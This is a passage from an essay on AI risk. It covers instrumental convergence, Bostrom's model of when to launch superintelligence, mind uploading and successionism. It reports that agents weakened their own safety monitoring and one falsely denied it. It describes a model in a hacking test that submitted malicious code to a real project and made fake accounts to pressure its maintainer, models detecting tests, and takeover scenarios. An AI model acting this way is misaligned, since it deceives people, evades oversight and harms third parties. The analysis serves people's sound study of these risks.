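Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that AIs with very different goals would have many of the same reasons to act. Whether an AI's goal was to cure cancer or make paperclips, it would be more likely to succeed if it stayed switched on, kept that goal, and had more money and computers. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. If this is right, an AI might resist shutdown even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

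These reasons are much stronger for some goals than for others. An AI that has to book a flight by Friday needs a payment card and needs to keep running until then, but it doesn't need to own the airline. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the idea by asking what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. He found that it would tend to preserve those desires, leave less to chance and keep more options open, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources. He concluded that the tendencies he did find support Bostrom's fear only weakly.

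Companies, however, want AI that can run a research programme or a business for months, not agents with random desires. Money, computers and staying switched on are all useful for those goals. Gallow's result is therefore a good reply to the claim that *every* goal would lead an AI to seek power, but it is less reassuring about the AI that people are trying to build.

There is some evidence of AI agents removing obstacles to their work. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that the agents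 might only have been too persistent, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Switching off a monitor to finish a task is roughly the behavior Omohundro predicted, but neither case shows an agent trying to gain power for later use or to avoid being shut down.

### Giving a machine the right goals

Early writers often treated the choice of goals as a problem of wording. Swoboda and colleagues compare it to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found he could not eat. Language models have made this problem less worrying because they can infer limits that a request leaves unstated, such as that a model asked for help with a mathematical problem shouldn't interfere with the solar system to solve it. But a model can infer what people want without sharing their goals, and nobody has a reliable method for making it share them.

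Companies mostly train a model by rewarding answers that score well. A physicist or programmer wants a correct answer, but a model can also score well by fooling the grader. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made this point in Toronto in November 2026. He said that getting a system to produce answers people like does not ensure that it pursues the goals they intended, the journalist Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*.

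Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, develop the same worry in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow an AI instead of designing it. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the AI performs well, but cannot read its goals from those numbers. They mainly compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured only ancestors who passed on their genes, yet it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. Training an AI to please people might likewise lead it to prefer something that merely accompanied pleasing them. Once it was powerful enough, it could get more of that thing without us.

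The philosopher William MacAskill, who also takes the danger from AI seriously, objected in a review of the book that evolution is a poor comparison for AI training because evolution had no foresight, whereas developers can test a model in many situations and retrain it if it behaves badly. He added that an AI could have goals somewhat different from ours without wanting anything that would kill us all. The example of contraception partly supports him, since there are still more than eight billion people, and most adults who can have children do. Yudkowsky and Soares show how training could go wrong, but their argument does not justify near certainty that the result would be fatal.

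MacAskill's point about testing holds only if an AI behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. In another of the Toronto lectures, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems can detect that they are being tested, and already adjust their behaviour to what the tester appears to want (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

### The incident of July 2026

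The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, accidentally discovered a serious failure. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a standard hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and took actions that affected real people or organisations.

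In the worst run, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that the target uses. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted such code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

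Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the exercises incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more unusual methods. The testers had also not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because they had not realised that models with safety training would need the instruction. These mistakes explain why Mythos 5 looked for another way to get the flag, but they are a poor excuse for lying to a stranger, which safety training should have prevented anyway.

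The model also often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. To test whether this explained its behaviour, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in a simulated environment (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model again reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

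Mythos 5 could often identify the harm and often attacked anyway, which is useful evidence about whether an AI that can recognize our values will act on them. It also supports the claim that companies cannot yet reliably give a model the goals they intend, since the model's makers had tried to train it to behave well. But the model was working on a narrow task, and in 34 of the original 43 runs it stayed within the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues did not find that it had a secret long-term plan.

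Järviniemi and colleagues found similar though less prominent results in models from other providers. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken actions AISI had not approved. In simulations reported in September, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much they had improved.

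Anthropic had already found four other incidents in which Claude models acted on the real internet during hacking exercises. These are weaker evidence of bad goals, because another company had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access and had then connected it by mistake. Anthropic searched a very large number of other transcripts and found no other case as severe as those four.

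### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

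In the takeover he had in mind, AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and someone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can, according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*.

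A few days later, in an interview with Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk of a takeover within the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year on the current path. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that he thinks a superintelligence built without such precautions has a well over 30 percent chance of leading to a takeover. He thought no single existing method had a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

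Part of his alarm comes from METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, so his forecast shares the weaknesses of that evidence. If the acceleration was a single jump, his forecast of one in three for the coming year is probably too high. His estimate of what would happen after superintelligence arrived does not depend on METR's finding.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued against this kind of forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. People decide what an AI may control, and usually trust a system with important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. An AI that took instructions too literally would fail at ordinary office tasks long before anyone let it run a factory. So Narayanan and Kapoor would put more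 effort into restricting what AI can access, monitoring it and recovering from failures than into giving it perfect goals.

The July incident gives some support to both sides. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stepped in, and the attacks failed. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect people to control a flawed AI in this way. But by then the activity had gone on for three days, according to the technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Mythos 5 had also made its own account on the website where it submitted its code. An AI can sometimes acquire power that nobody decided to grant it, and a much more capable one could presumably acquire more before anybody noticed.

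Christiano also expects people to make an AI's job easier. Gibbs reports his view that an AI could recruit human allies or play governments and companies off against each other, and leave the public unsure whether the AI or the government was to blame. His disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore largely about whether AI could get far ahead of the people monitoring it. They expect powerful AI to spread through society over decades, giving people many chances to correct mistakes. Christiano fears that the decisive developments could happen inside a few companies within months.

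### What the worried want

Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft. He argues that if a company later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its work and carry on. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that better security would take at least months and possibly a year. Christiano admits that few people share his view. His demand is modest compared with his fears, and it would leave companies free to build superintelligence once their security improved.

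Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI. Besides the treaty Yudkowsky defended in January, their book proposes international monitoring of anyone who owns more computing power than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024. The threshold is so low because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous AI would need. It would bring many universities and ordinary businesses under inspection, and it might have to fall further as researchers found ways to do more with fewer chips. Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban the publication of research that makes AI training more efficient.

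A ban on building superintelligence would make sense if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it would almost certainly kill everyone. If the risk were 10 percent, a government would have to weigh that risk against the cures and other benefits people would lose by waiting, and against the danger of enforcing the ban by war.

Yudkowsky does not want humanity to wait forever, and has suggested using the time to make people more intelligent by biological means so that they might solve the problem of giving AI the right goals. He is still a transhumanist in that respect, but he now wants the enhanced humans to come first. If they were selected as embryos, the treaty would have to hold for at least twenty years before the oldest could begin work.

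## When the risk of superintelligence would be worth taking

Under the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want, many people would die of old age while waiting for cures that a superintelligence might have found. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long we should wait if we count only the interests of people alive today (a person-affecting view). On that view, extinction is bad because it kills about eight billion people early, not because it prevents later generations from existing.

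Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, whereas other writers have likened it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but will soon die anyway without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. Max More had made the same argument from ageing in the January debate, but Bostrom works out how much risk it could justify.

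### Now or never

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it, roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. He assumes that with it, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average.

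Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people already have, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33 percent.

The general formula also allows for the quality of life. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after, launching is better on average when

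x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

If life became twice as good, the limit for the 20-year gain would rise from 33 to 67 percent. The limit for the 1,400-year life would hardly move, because it is already so high.

At a 97 percent risk, launching superintelligence would give people an average of 42 more years of life, slightly more than the 40 they can expect now. But that average combines a 3 percent chance of an enormously long life with a 97 percent chance of dying today. Bostrom says few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

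The limit also depends on everyone getting the treatment. If only one person in a hundred got it and the rest still had 40 years, the average would be about 54 years and the limit about 25 percent. x covers only extinction. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some people alive, so the tolerable chance of building such a system could be higher than 97 percent. But it might also keep people alive in conditions worse than death, which the model leaves out.

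### How long to wait

People can also delay the launch while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that each year of research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, and that each year one in forty of the people now alive dies. It is worth waiting as long as another year saves more expected life than it costs. From his formula, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

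where r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. (If research removes a share g each year, r is −ln(1 − g), so a cut of 10 percent a year makes r about 0.105.) If the risk is already below this level, waiting only costs lives.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Wait if the risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
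| 1% | 69% | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1.0 years | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk favour an early launch. If the risk is 50 percent and research removes a hundredth of it each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by half a percentage point, while 2.5 percent of people die. If research removes nine tenths of the risk each year, the work is nearly finished in two years. Rates of progress between these extremes favour the longest waits. However, an early launch would mean accepting an even chance of extinction if progress is slow, compared with a chance of about 1 percent if it is fast.

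The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that deaths are spread evenly over time, with 2.5 percent of people dying each year from the start. But 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8 percent of humanity a year, because most people are still fairly young. The rate among people now alive will rise as they age. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 9.4 years with a death rate of 2.5 percent, and about 17 years with a rate of 1 percent.

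Discounting, which gives a benefit less weight the later it comes, also weakens the case for haste. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years, and a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk worth accepting in the now-or-never choice then falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

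This effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better, because impatient people also dislike waiting for the better life. Suppose life would be twice as good, with a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year. The best wait is then 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent, but 5.7 years at 5 percent.

Bostrom's calculations also assume that only superintelligence can greatly extend life. If doctors found another way to slow ageing, people could wait for safer AI with much less risk of dying first. In his example, a treatment arrives in five years and cuts age-related decline by 90 percent. People could then wait 50 years at about the risk of death that they now face in less than ten. He treats this as a variation on the main model and does not estimate how likely such a treatment is, although the right waiting time depends heavily on that likelihood.

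### Fast to AGI, then a pause

Bostrom sums up his practical conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks companies should move quickly until they can build AGI, then pause briefly before they deploy it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then examine the real system and use it to help them. He expects progress to slow once they have solved the easier problems.

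In one of his examples, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50 percent. Research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk a year until AGI arrives, which leaves about 39 percent. It then removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for nearly four months, 25 percent for the next year, and less after that. The best pause is about 16 months, which leaves a risk of about 20 percent at launch.

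Under the same model, people who could choose when AGI arrives would do best to build it immediately and then pause for the same 16 months. Without the five years of slower research, the risk at launch would be about 26 percent. The extra six percentage points would be worth accepting because fewer people would die before the launch.

These rates of progress are assumptions. Researchers plausibly learn more from a real system than from its weaker predecessors, but Christiano's warning that AI can recognise tests is a serious problem for the plan. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, a system with an 80 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 80 percent of the time. A system that recognised the tests and had the goal of being deployed might pass every time.

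Somebody would also have to carry out the pause. Bostrom thinks it would be relatively attractive for the leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, well short of the 16 in his example. A government or treaty could impose a longer pause, but he worries that this could move the work into military or secret programmes, require totalitarian enforcement, or never end. People might keep postponing the launch if each new group in charge is healthy enough to wait a few more decades.

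### Whose operation is it?

A patient who chooses surgery risks only her own life, but launching superintelligence would risk everyone's, and people have different reasons to want it. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with sixty years left nearly thirteen years. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick or poor generally have reason to prefer an earlier launch. If society gives extra weight to those who are worst off, as many ethicists think it should, the best launch date probably moves earlier too.

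Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for many years, objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban. He asks that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

One reply is that the people who will die during a delay have not consented to the delay either. However, we usually demand more of someone who puts other people's lives at risk than of someone who fails to rescue them. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if the operation would probably save him. So the lack of consent is a stronger objection to launching than to waiting. A majority vote would still leave billions of people exposed to a risk they had rejected, and children could not vote. A vote would be much fairer than leaving the decision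 to a few companies, but it is a weaker standard of consent than we apply to surgery.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that we can compare the consequences of different choices without settling who should decide. That is true, but consent can affect which choice is right as well as how it should be made. Someone may reasonably accept a 20 percent risk for herself and still think it wrong to impose it on a neighbour.

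### Killing 97 percent to save the rest

A reader of the paper raised a more disturbing objection. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies in the launch. If a superintelligence would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent a life of 1,400 years, the average would again be 42 years. The simple model therefore favours launching it, just as it favours a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Almost everyone would find the certain death of 97 percent of people monstrous. Yet if we care at all about future generations, the 97 percent chance of killing everyone looks worse, because the surviving 3 percent could have descendants.

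Bostrom answered that the model shows only the conditions under which launching superintelligence raises life expectancy, and that he does not call a 97 percent risk acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. People who care about equality might also object to a deal in which some people die and others live for centuries.

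These replies distinguish the two deals, but a company that launched a machine it knew would probably kill everyone would be doing more than letting technology advance. The objection also applies at much lower risks. In the timing model with progress of 10 percent a year, people should launch when the risk has fallen to 19 percent. In expected deaths, that equals killing about 1.5 billion people for certain, and hardly anyone would approve of killing them so that the rest could live longer.

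### What people want

Häggström also thinks that Bostrom's model measures the wrong thing. It counts how long and how well people live, but people want other things too. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth a chance of living to 1,000, would dismiss the question as absurd rather than accept even a 1 percent risk.

Many people may want a very long life less than Bostrom assumes. This is a guess, but there is some evidence for it. In the PhilPapers Survey, about as many philosophers would refuse immortality as would choose it. Bostrom considers the view that seventy years or so make a full life and that later years add little. He agrees that if this view is right, people should wait much longer, but he suspects that it is plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80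 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have, but weak evidence about whether they would want another thousand years.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom had thought that care for relatives might roughly cancel out, because grandparents would wait for the sake of their grandchildren, while young people would hurry for the sake of their parents. But the wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out in this way. If a woman values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 more years of her own life, the highest acceptable risk for her in the now-or-never choice falls from 97 percent to 49, even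 though this still counts only what matters to someone already alive.

It is unclear how strong this wish is. Another participant in the discussion cited a study by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and his colleagues, in which most people, when asked plainly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. Many more did when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. So Häggström may be right that people would reject Bostrom's gamble, but concern for distant generations might not be their main reason.

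### If future generations count

On an impersonal view, the deaths of people now alive matter but are a tiny part of what is at stake. The main reason not to wait is then the chance that something else ruins humanity's future first. Suppose that chance is 0.1 percent a year and research removes 10 percent of the remaining AI risk each year. By the same kind of calculation, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to about 1 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, that means waiting about 38 years instead of 9.4. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" uses the same reasoning, but the delay here is shorter because research keeps making AI safer.

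A pause could also become permanent, and Bostrom considers it an existential catastrophe if people can never become posthuman. Suppose a long pause has a 10 percent chance of never ending and otherwise makes AI almost perfectly safe. The pause would be well worth that chance if launching now carried a 50 percent risk of extinction, but not if it carried a 5 percent risk. So even someone who cares mostly about future generations needs to estimate the danger before supporting a ban.

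Philosophers disagree about whether the person-affecting view or the impersonal view is right. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer defends a version of the person-affecting view by asking whether any particular person could object to an act out of self-interest. A drowning stranger could object if you did not rescue him, but if you do not create a happy person, nobody exists to object. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley replies with imaginary cases in which one person splits into two. He argues that these cases give the person-affecting view problems about as troubling as those of the impersonal view, in addition to its own, and concludes that the impersonal view is better on balance.

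### A change of mind or a change of question?

Bostrom seems mainly to have changed the question he is asking. *Superintelligence* (2014) called reducing existential risk our principal moral priority "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". Häggström observes that Bostrom has not withdrawn his view that AI could well cause human extinction, and has not joined those who would welcome AI as humanity's replacement. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered, but wanted to work out what it implies as one part of a more complicated ethics. His earlier papers had mostly worked out the implications of the impersonal view.

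Bostrom says he will leave the impersonal view for later. Häggström calls this "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions that readers will draw. Bostrom had planned to include an analysis from that view, but he set it aside and admitted that it might never get done. If superintelligence is only a few years away, publishing half of the comparison could affect what people do before they see the other half. Häggström especially fears that the paper will encourage Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to hurry.

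Philosophers routinely work out what a single moral view implies, and Bostrom states his assumption in both the abstract and the conclusion and says that the analysis supports no particular policy. But he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, in a sentence that does not limit the claim to the person-affecting view. The analogy is appropriate only if the people alive today are the only ones who count. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and the slogan about the harbour as general support for speeding up AI, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

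## Uploaded minds and machine successors

Bostrom's calculations assume that the people who live for 1,400 years after a successful launch are the same people who were alive before it. That is easy to accept if medicine keeps their bodies healthy, but harder if people eventually run on computers, as many transhumanists expect, because the digital minds might not be the same people. According to *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024), the later stages of enhancement would require either running people on computers or giving them an artificial nervous system.

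### How uploading would work

Mind uploading means copying a brain's structure into a computer, which then runs as that mind. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec described a version in which the patient stays awake. A robot surgeon opens her skull, measures the top layer of her brain and writes a program that behaves exactly like that layer. She presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program. If she notices no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next one. By the end, her skull is empty and she is running on a computer without having lost her train of thought. Later writers imagine tiny machines that replace one neuron at a time.

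*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) considered a less exotic method. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them. Software would then trace the neurons and their connections and build a working model. An emulation, in this sense, reproduces the brain's inner workings as well as its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a woman's diary. The model might write just like her, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one.

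Researchers have made a lot of progress since 2008:

| | Earlier | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that electrodes record at once | A few hundred | Several thousand |
| Neurons that researchers film at once, using dyes or proteins that glow when a cell is active | A few thousand | About a million, in mice |
| Complete wiring diagrams | A roundworm | Several adult fruit flies as well |
| Cost of tracing one neuron | About $16,500, in the roundworm | About $100, in young zebrafish |

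The roundworm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, yet models of it reproduce only some of its behaviour. The diagram shows which neurons connect but not what each one does, and Zanichelli and colleagues call working out neurons' functions from their connections an unsolved problem. When they wrote, nobody had recorded every signal from even 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once.

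Tracing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 each, and human neurons are larger and more tangled than those of a young fish. AI has already helped cut the cost and could cut it much further. Contributors to the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought emulations of whole human brains would probably come in the distant future or after AGI, if at all. So the first digital minds as capable as ours will probably be AI systems rather than uploaded humans.

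### Would an upload be conscious?

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, assumes that engineers can make a chip that does exactly what a given neuron does. He asks what would happen to a man's experience as chips replaced his neurons one by one. It might vanish when a particular chip went in, but it is hard to believe that so much depends on one neuron. If it faded instead, the man would at some point see the world in washed-out colours while sincerely telling everyone that nothing had changed, because the chips would make him say whatever his neurons would have. Chalmers finds it implausible that anyone could be so wrong about his own experience. He concludes that the man would stay fully conscious, and that a complete upload would be conscious too.

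People can be that wrong about their own experience, however. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. The comparison is only partial, because these patients walk into furniture and the man with perfect chips would not. John Danaher, who reviewed the debate for the IEET, suspects that the argument assumes what Chalmers wants to prove, that doing the same things is enough for having the same experience.

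The philosopher and biologist Massimo Pigliucci doubts that we could build such chips. In passages that Danaher quotes for the IEET, Pigliucci points out that neurons grow, form new connections and respond to chemical signals, and that nobody knows whether silicon could do the same. He also warns against confusing a simulation with the process it simulates, since a computer model of photosynthesis makes no sugar. Chalmers agrees that some properties depend on the material, but thinks others depend only on organisation, since a simulated calculator really does add. They disagree about which kind of property consciousness is, and nobody has an experiment that could settle this.

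### A copy made while the original lives

Even if an upload is conscious, it might not be the person who was scanned. Imagine that a clinic scans Dave's brain on Monday without harming him and starts running the copy. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the copy DigiDave. BioDave goes home to Dave's house and friends, and hardly anyone would say that he should give them up to DigiDave. On Tuesday the clinic tells BioDave that it was supposed to destroy the original, and asks him to come back. If going back would mean death for BioDave, then Dave might also have died if the clinic had destroyed the original during Monday's scan.

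BioDave would surely not agree to die just because he was told he was already safe in the computer. Destructive uploading, in which the clinic destroys the brain as it scans it, has the same result without anyone having to ask him afterward. If Dave does not survive as DigiDave when his brain is left intact, it is hard to see how destroying it could help. Pigliucci, quoted in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres 2025), calls destructive uploading "a very technologically sophisticated" form of suicide.

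One reply is that Dave survives as whoever is most closely connected to him, which is BioDave if BioDave is alive and DigiDave if not. But then whether DigiDave is Dave would depend on whether someone else, BioDave, is still alive.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit suggested a better reply. In his thought experiment, surgeons put each half of your brain into a different body, and both people wake up remembering your life. They are two people, so they cannot both be identical to you. Yet if only one half had survived, we would say that you had survived, and a double success hardly seems as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters is the continuation of your memories and character, whether or not the result is strictly you. Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, objects to uploading that nobody can duplicate a self, since you cannot be in France and China at once. That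 is true, but Parfit can accept it because his view does not require the upload to be you.

If Parfit is right, BioDave should hardly mind going back to the clinic, since he would lose only what he has experienced since Monday, but few of us could feel that way. Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading makes sense only if a mind is an abstract object that could have many instances, as a book has many copies. Burning a manuscript after photocopying it does not destroy the novel, but most theories of personal identity treat a person as more like the manuscript than the novel. Some transhumanists agree. According to The New Atlantis, the transhumanist philosopher Patrick Hopkins thinks that people who hope to move a mind to a computer are treating the mind like a soul that can leave the body.

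### Replacing the brain a little at a time

Chalmers would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading, but he is reasonably confident that people could survive the gradual kind. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain every month for 100 months, and he stays conscious throughout. The argument has two premises:

1. The patient each month is the same person as the patient the month before.
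2. If so, the patient after 100 months is the same person as Dave.

Anyone who thinks that a change of 1 percent could kill Dave can imagine smaller steps, down to a single neuron, and we lose neurons all the time without dying. Still, small steps can add up. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but eventually no heap is left. Perhaps Dave survives a little less each month. Chalmers answers that our bodies also replace the matter in our brains over the years, so by this reasoning we might all be dying slowly. His reply is strong, but the body replaces biological matter with more of the same, and a critic may think the switch to silicon is what kills Dave.

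The American philosophers Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi are pessimistic about both methods. They argue that if copying a whole brain does not move the person into the copy, copying it in pieces should not either. Schneider has also objected that ordinary objects move through space along a continuous path, whereas an upload could start running on a server a thousand miles from the brain. This is a good objection to any method that sends the brain's work to a distant computer, including one that Chalmers describes. It does not apply to chips that stay inside Dave's skull, each in the position of the neuron it replaces. Dave would then have an artificial brain, but sending his mind to another computer or keeping a backup of it would raise the problem of the copy again.

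A puzzle from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes makes even this case less certain. He imagined someone collecting a ship's old planks as carpenters replaced them, then building a second ship from the old planks. If Dave's surgeons froze every piece of his brain they removed and later put the pieces back together, a man might wake up with Dave's original brain and most of his memories. Many people would call that man Dave, and the man with the chips would then seem to be a copy made over eight years.

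Gradual replacement has the best claim to preserve a person, but researchers are instead mapping the wiring of dead brains by slicing them up, which would lead to destructive uploading. According to Torres, OpenAI head Sam Altman signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain preserved for uploading.

Most philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey thought that uploading is death, but Chalmers predicts that such doubts will seem faintly ridiculous once people have friends who have gradually uploaded and seem unchanged. He is probably right about what people would believe. But an upload who was only a copy would be just as sure that he was the original person, so his word would not settle the question. If uploading is death and everybody uploaded, humans would die out and other minds would replace them. This could happen without anyone intending it or any of the replacements complaining.

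### Replacement as a forecast

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Its supporters often add that AI will replace us anyway, but someone could believe that forecast and be horrified by it.

In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec predicted that our machines would outgrow us and that our genes would lose the evolutionary race to a new kind of competitor. He called the machines our children because they would inherit our culture, if not our DNA. But we normally hope that our children will care about us and do well after we die, without causing our deaths, so the comparison is not reassuring if the machines displace us.

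Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, made a more explicit argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that nobody governs the world or can set a single policy for it, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and go beyond the human level. Over time, he said, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He concluded that either AI or people enhanced by AI will inevitably succeed us, and he has urged people to welcome this.

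The last step of Sutton's argument is doubtful, because intelligence is only one source of power. Presidents, for example, are rarely the most intelligent people in their countries. A superintelligence might be different, but its power would still depend partly on what people connected it to. The lack of a world government also matters less than Sutton suggests, since countries have agreed to limit nuclear testing without one. Even if replacement were inevitable, that would not make it good, just as transhumanists do not usually think people should welcome death because it has been inevitable so far.

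The economist Robin Hanson argues that competition would lead to a similar future. *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that brain emulations, or "ems", arrive before other human-level AI. A company could copy a good em lawyer as often as it liked, so competition would push wages down to the cost of running the hardware. Few humans could live on such wages. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people, and most humans to live on investments, if they have any. He presents this as a forecast based on supply and demand, not as a goal.

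Hanson seems to have been wrong about which technology would come first, but his reasoning about wages applies just as well to AI systems that companies can copy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends that reasoning to politics and culture. Governments have had to look after their people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that gets its money from taxes on AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy or educated. Any company or government that refuses to replace people with AI risks losing to one that replaces them. Humanity could lose its influence this way without any machine rebelling.

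Hanson's future differs from that of Kulveit and colleagues in an important way, because ems would have human memories and feelings. On Parfit's view, the people whose brains they came from would have something as good as survival. Nobody would survive in this way in a world of AI systems that had never been human.

### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

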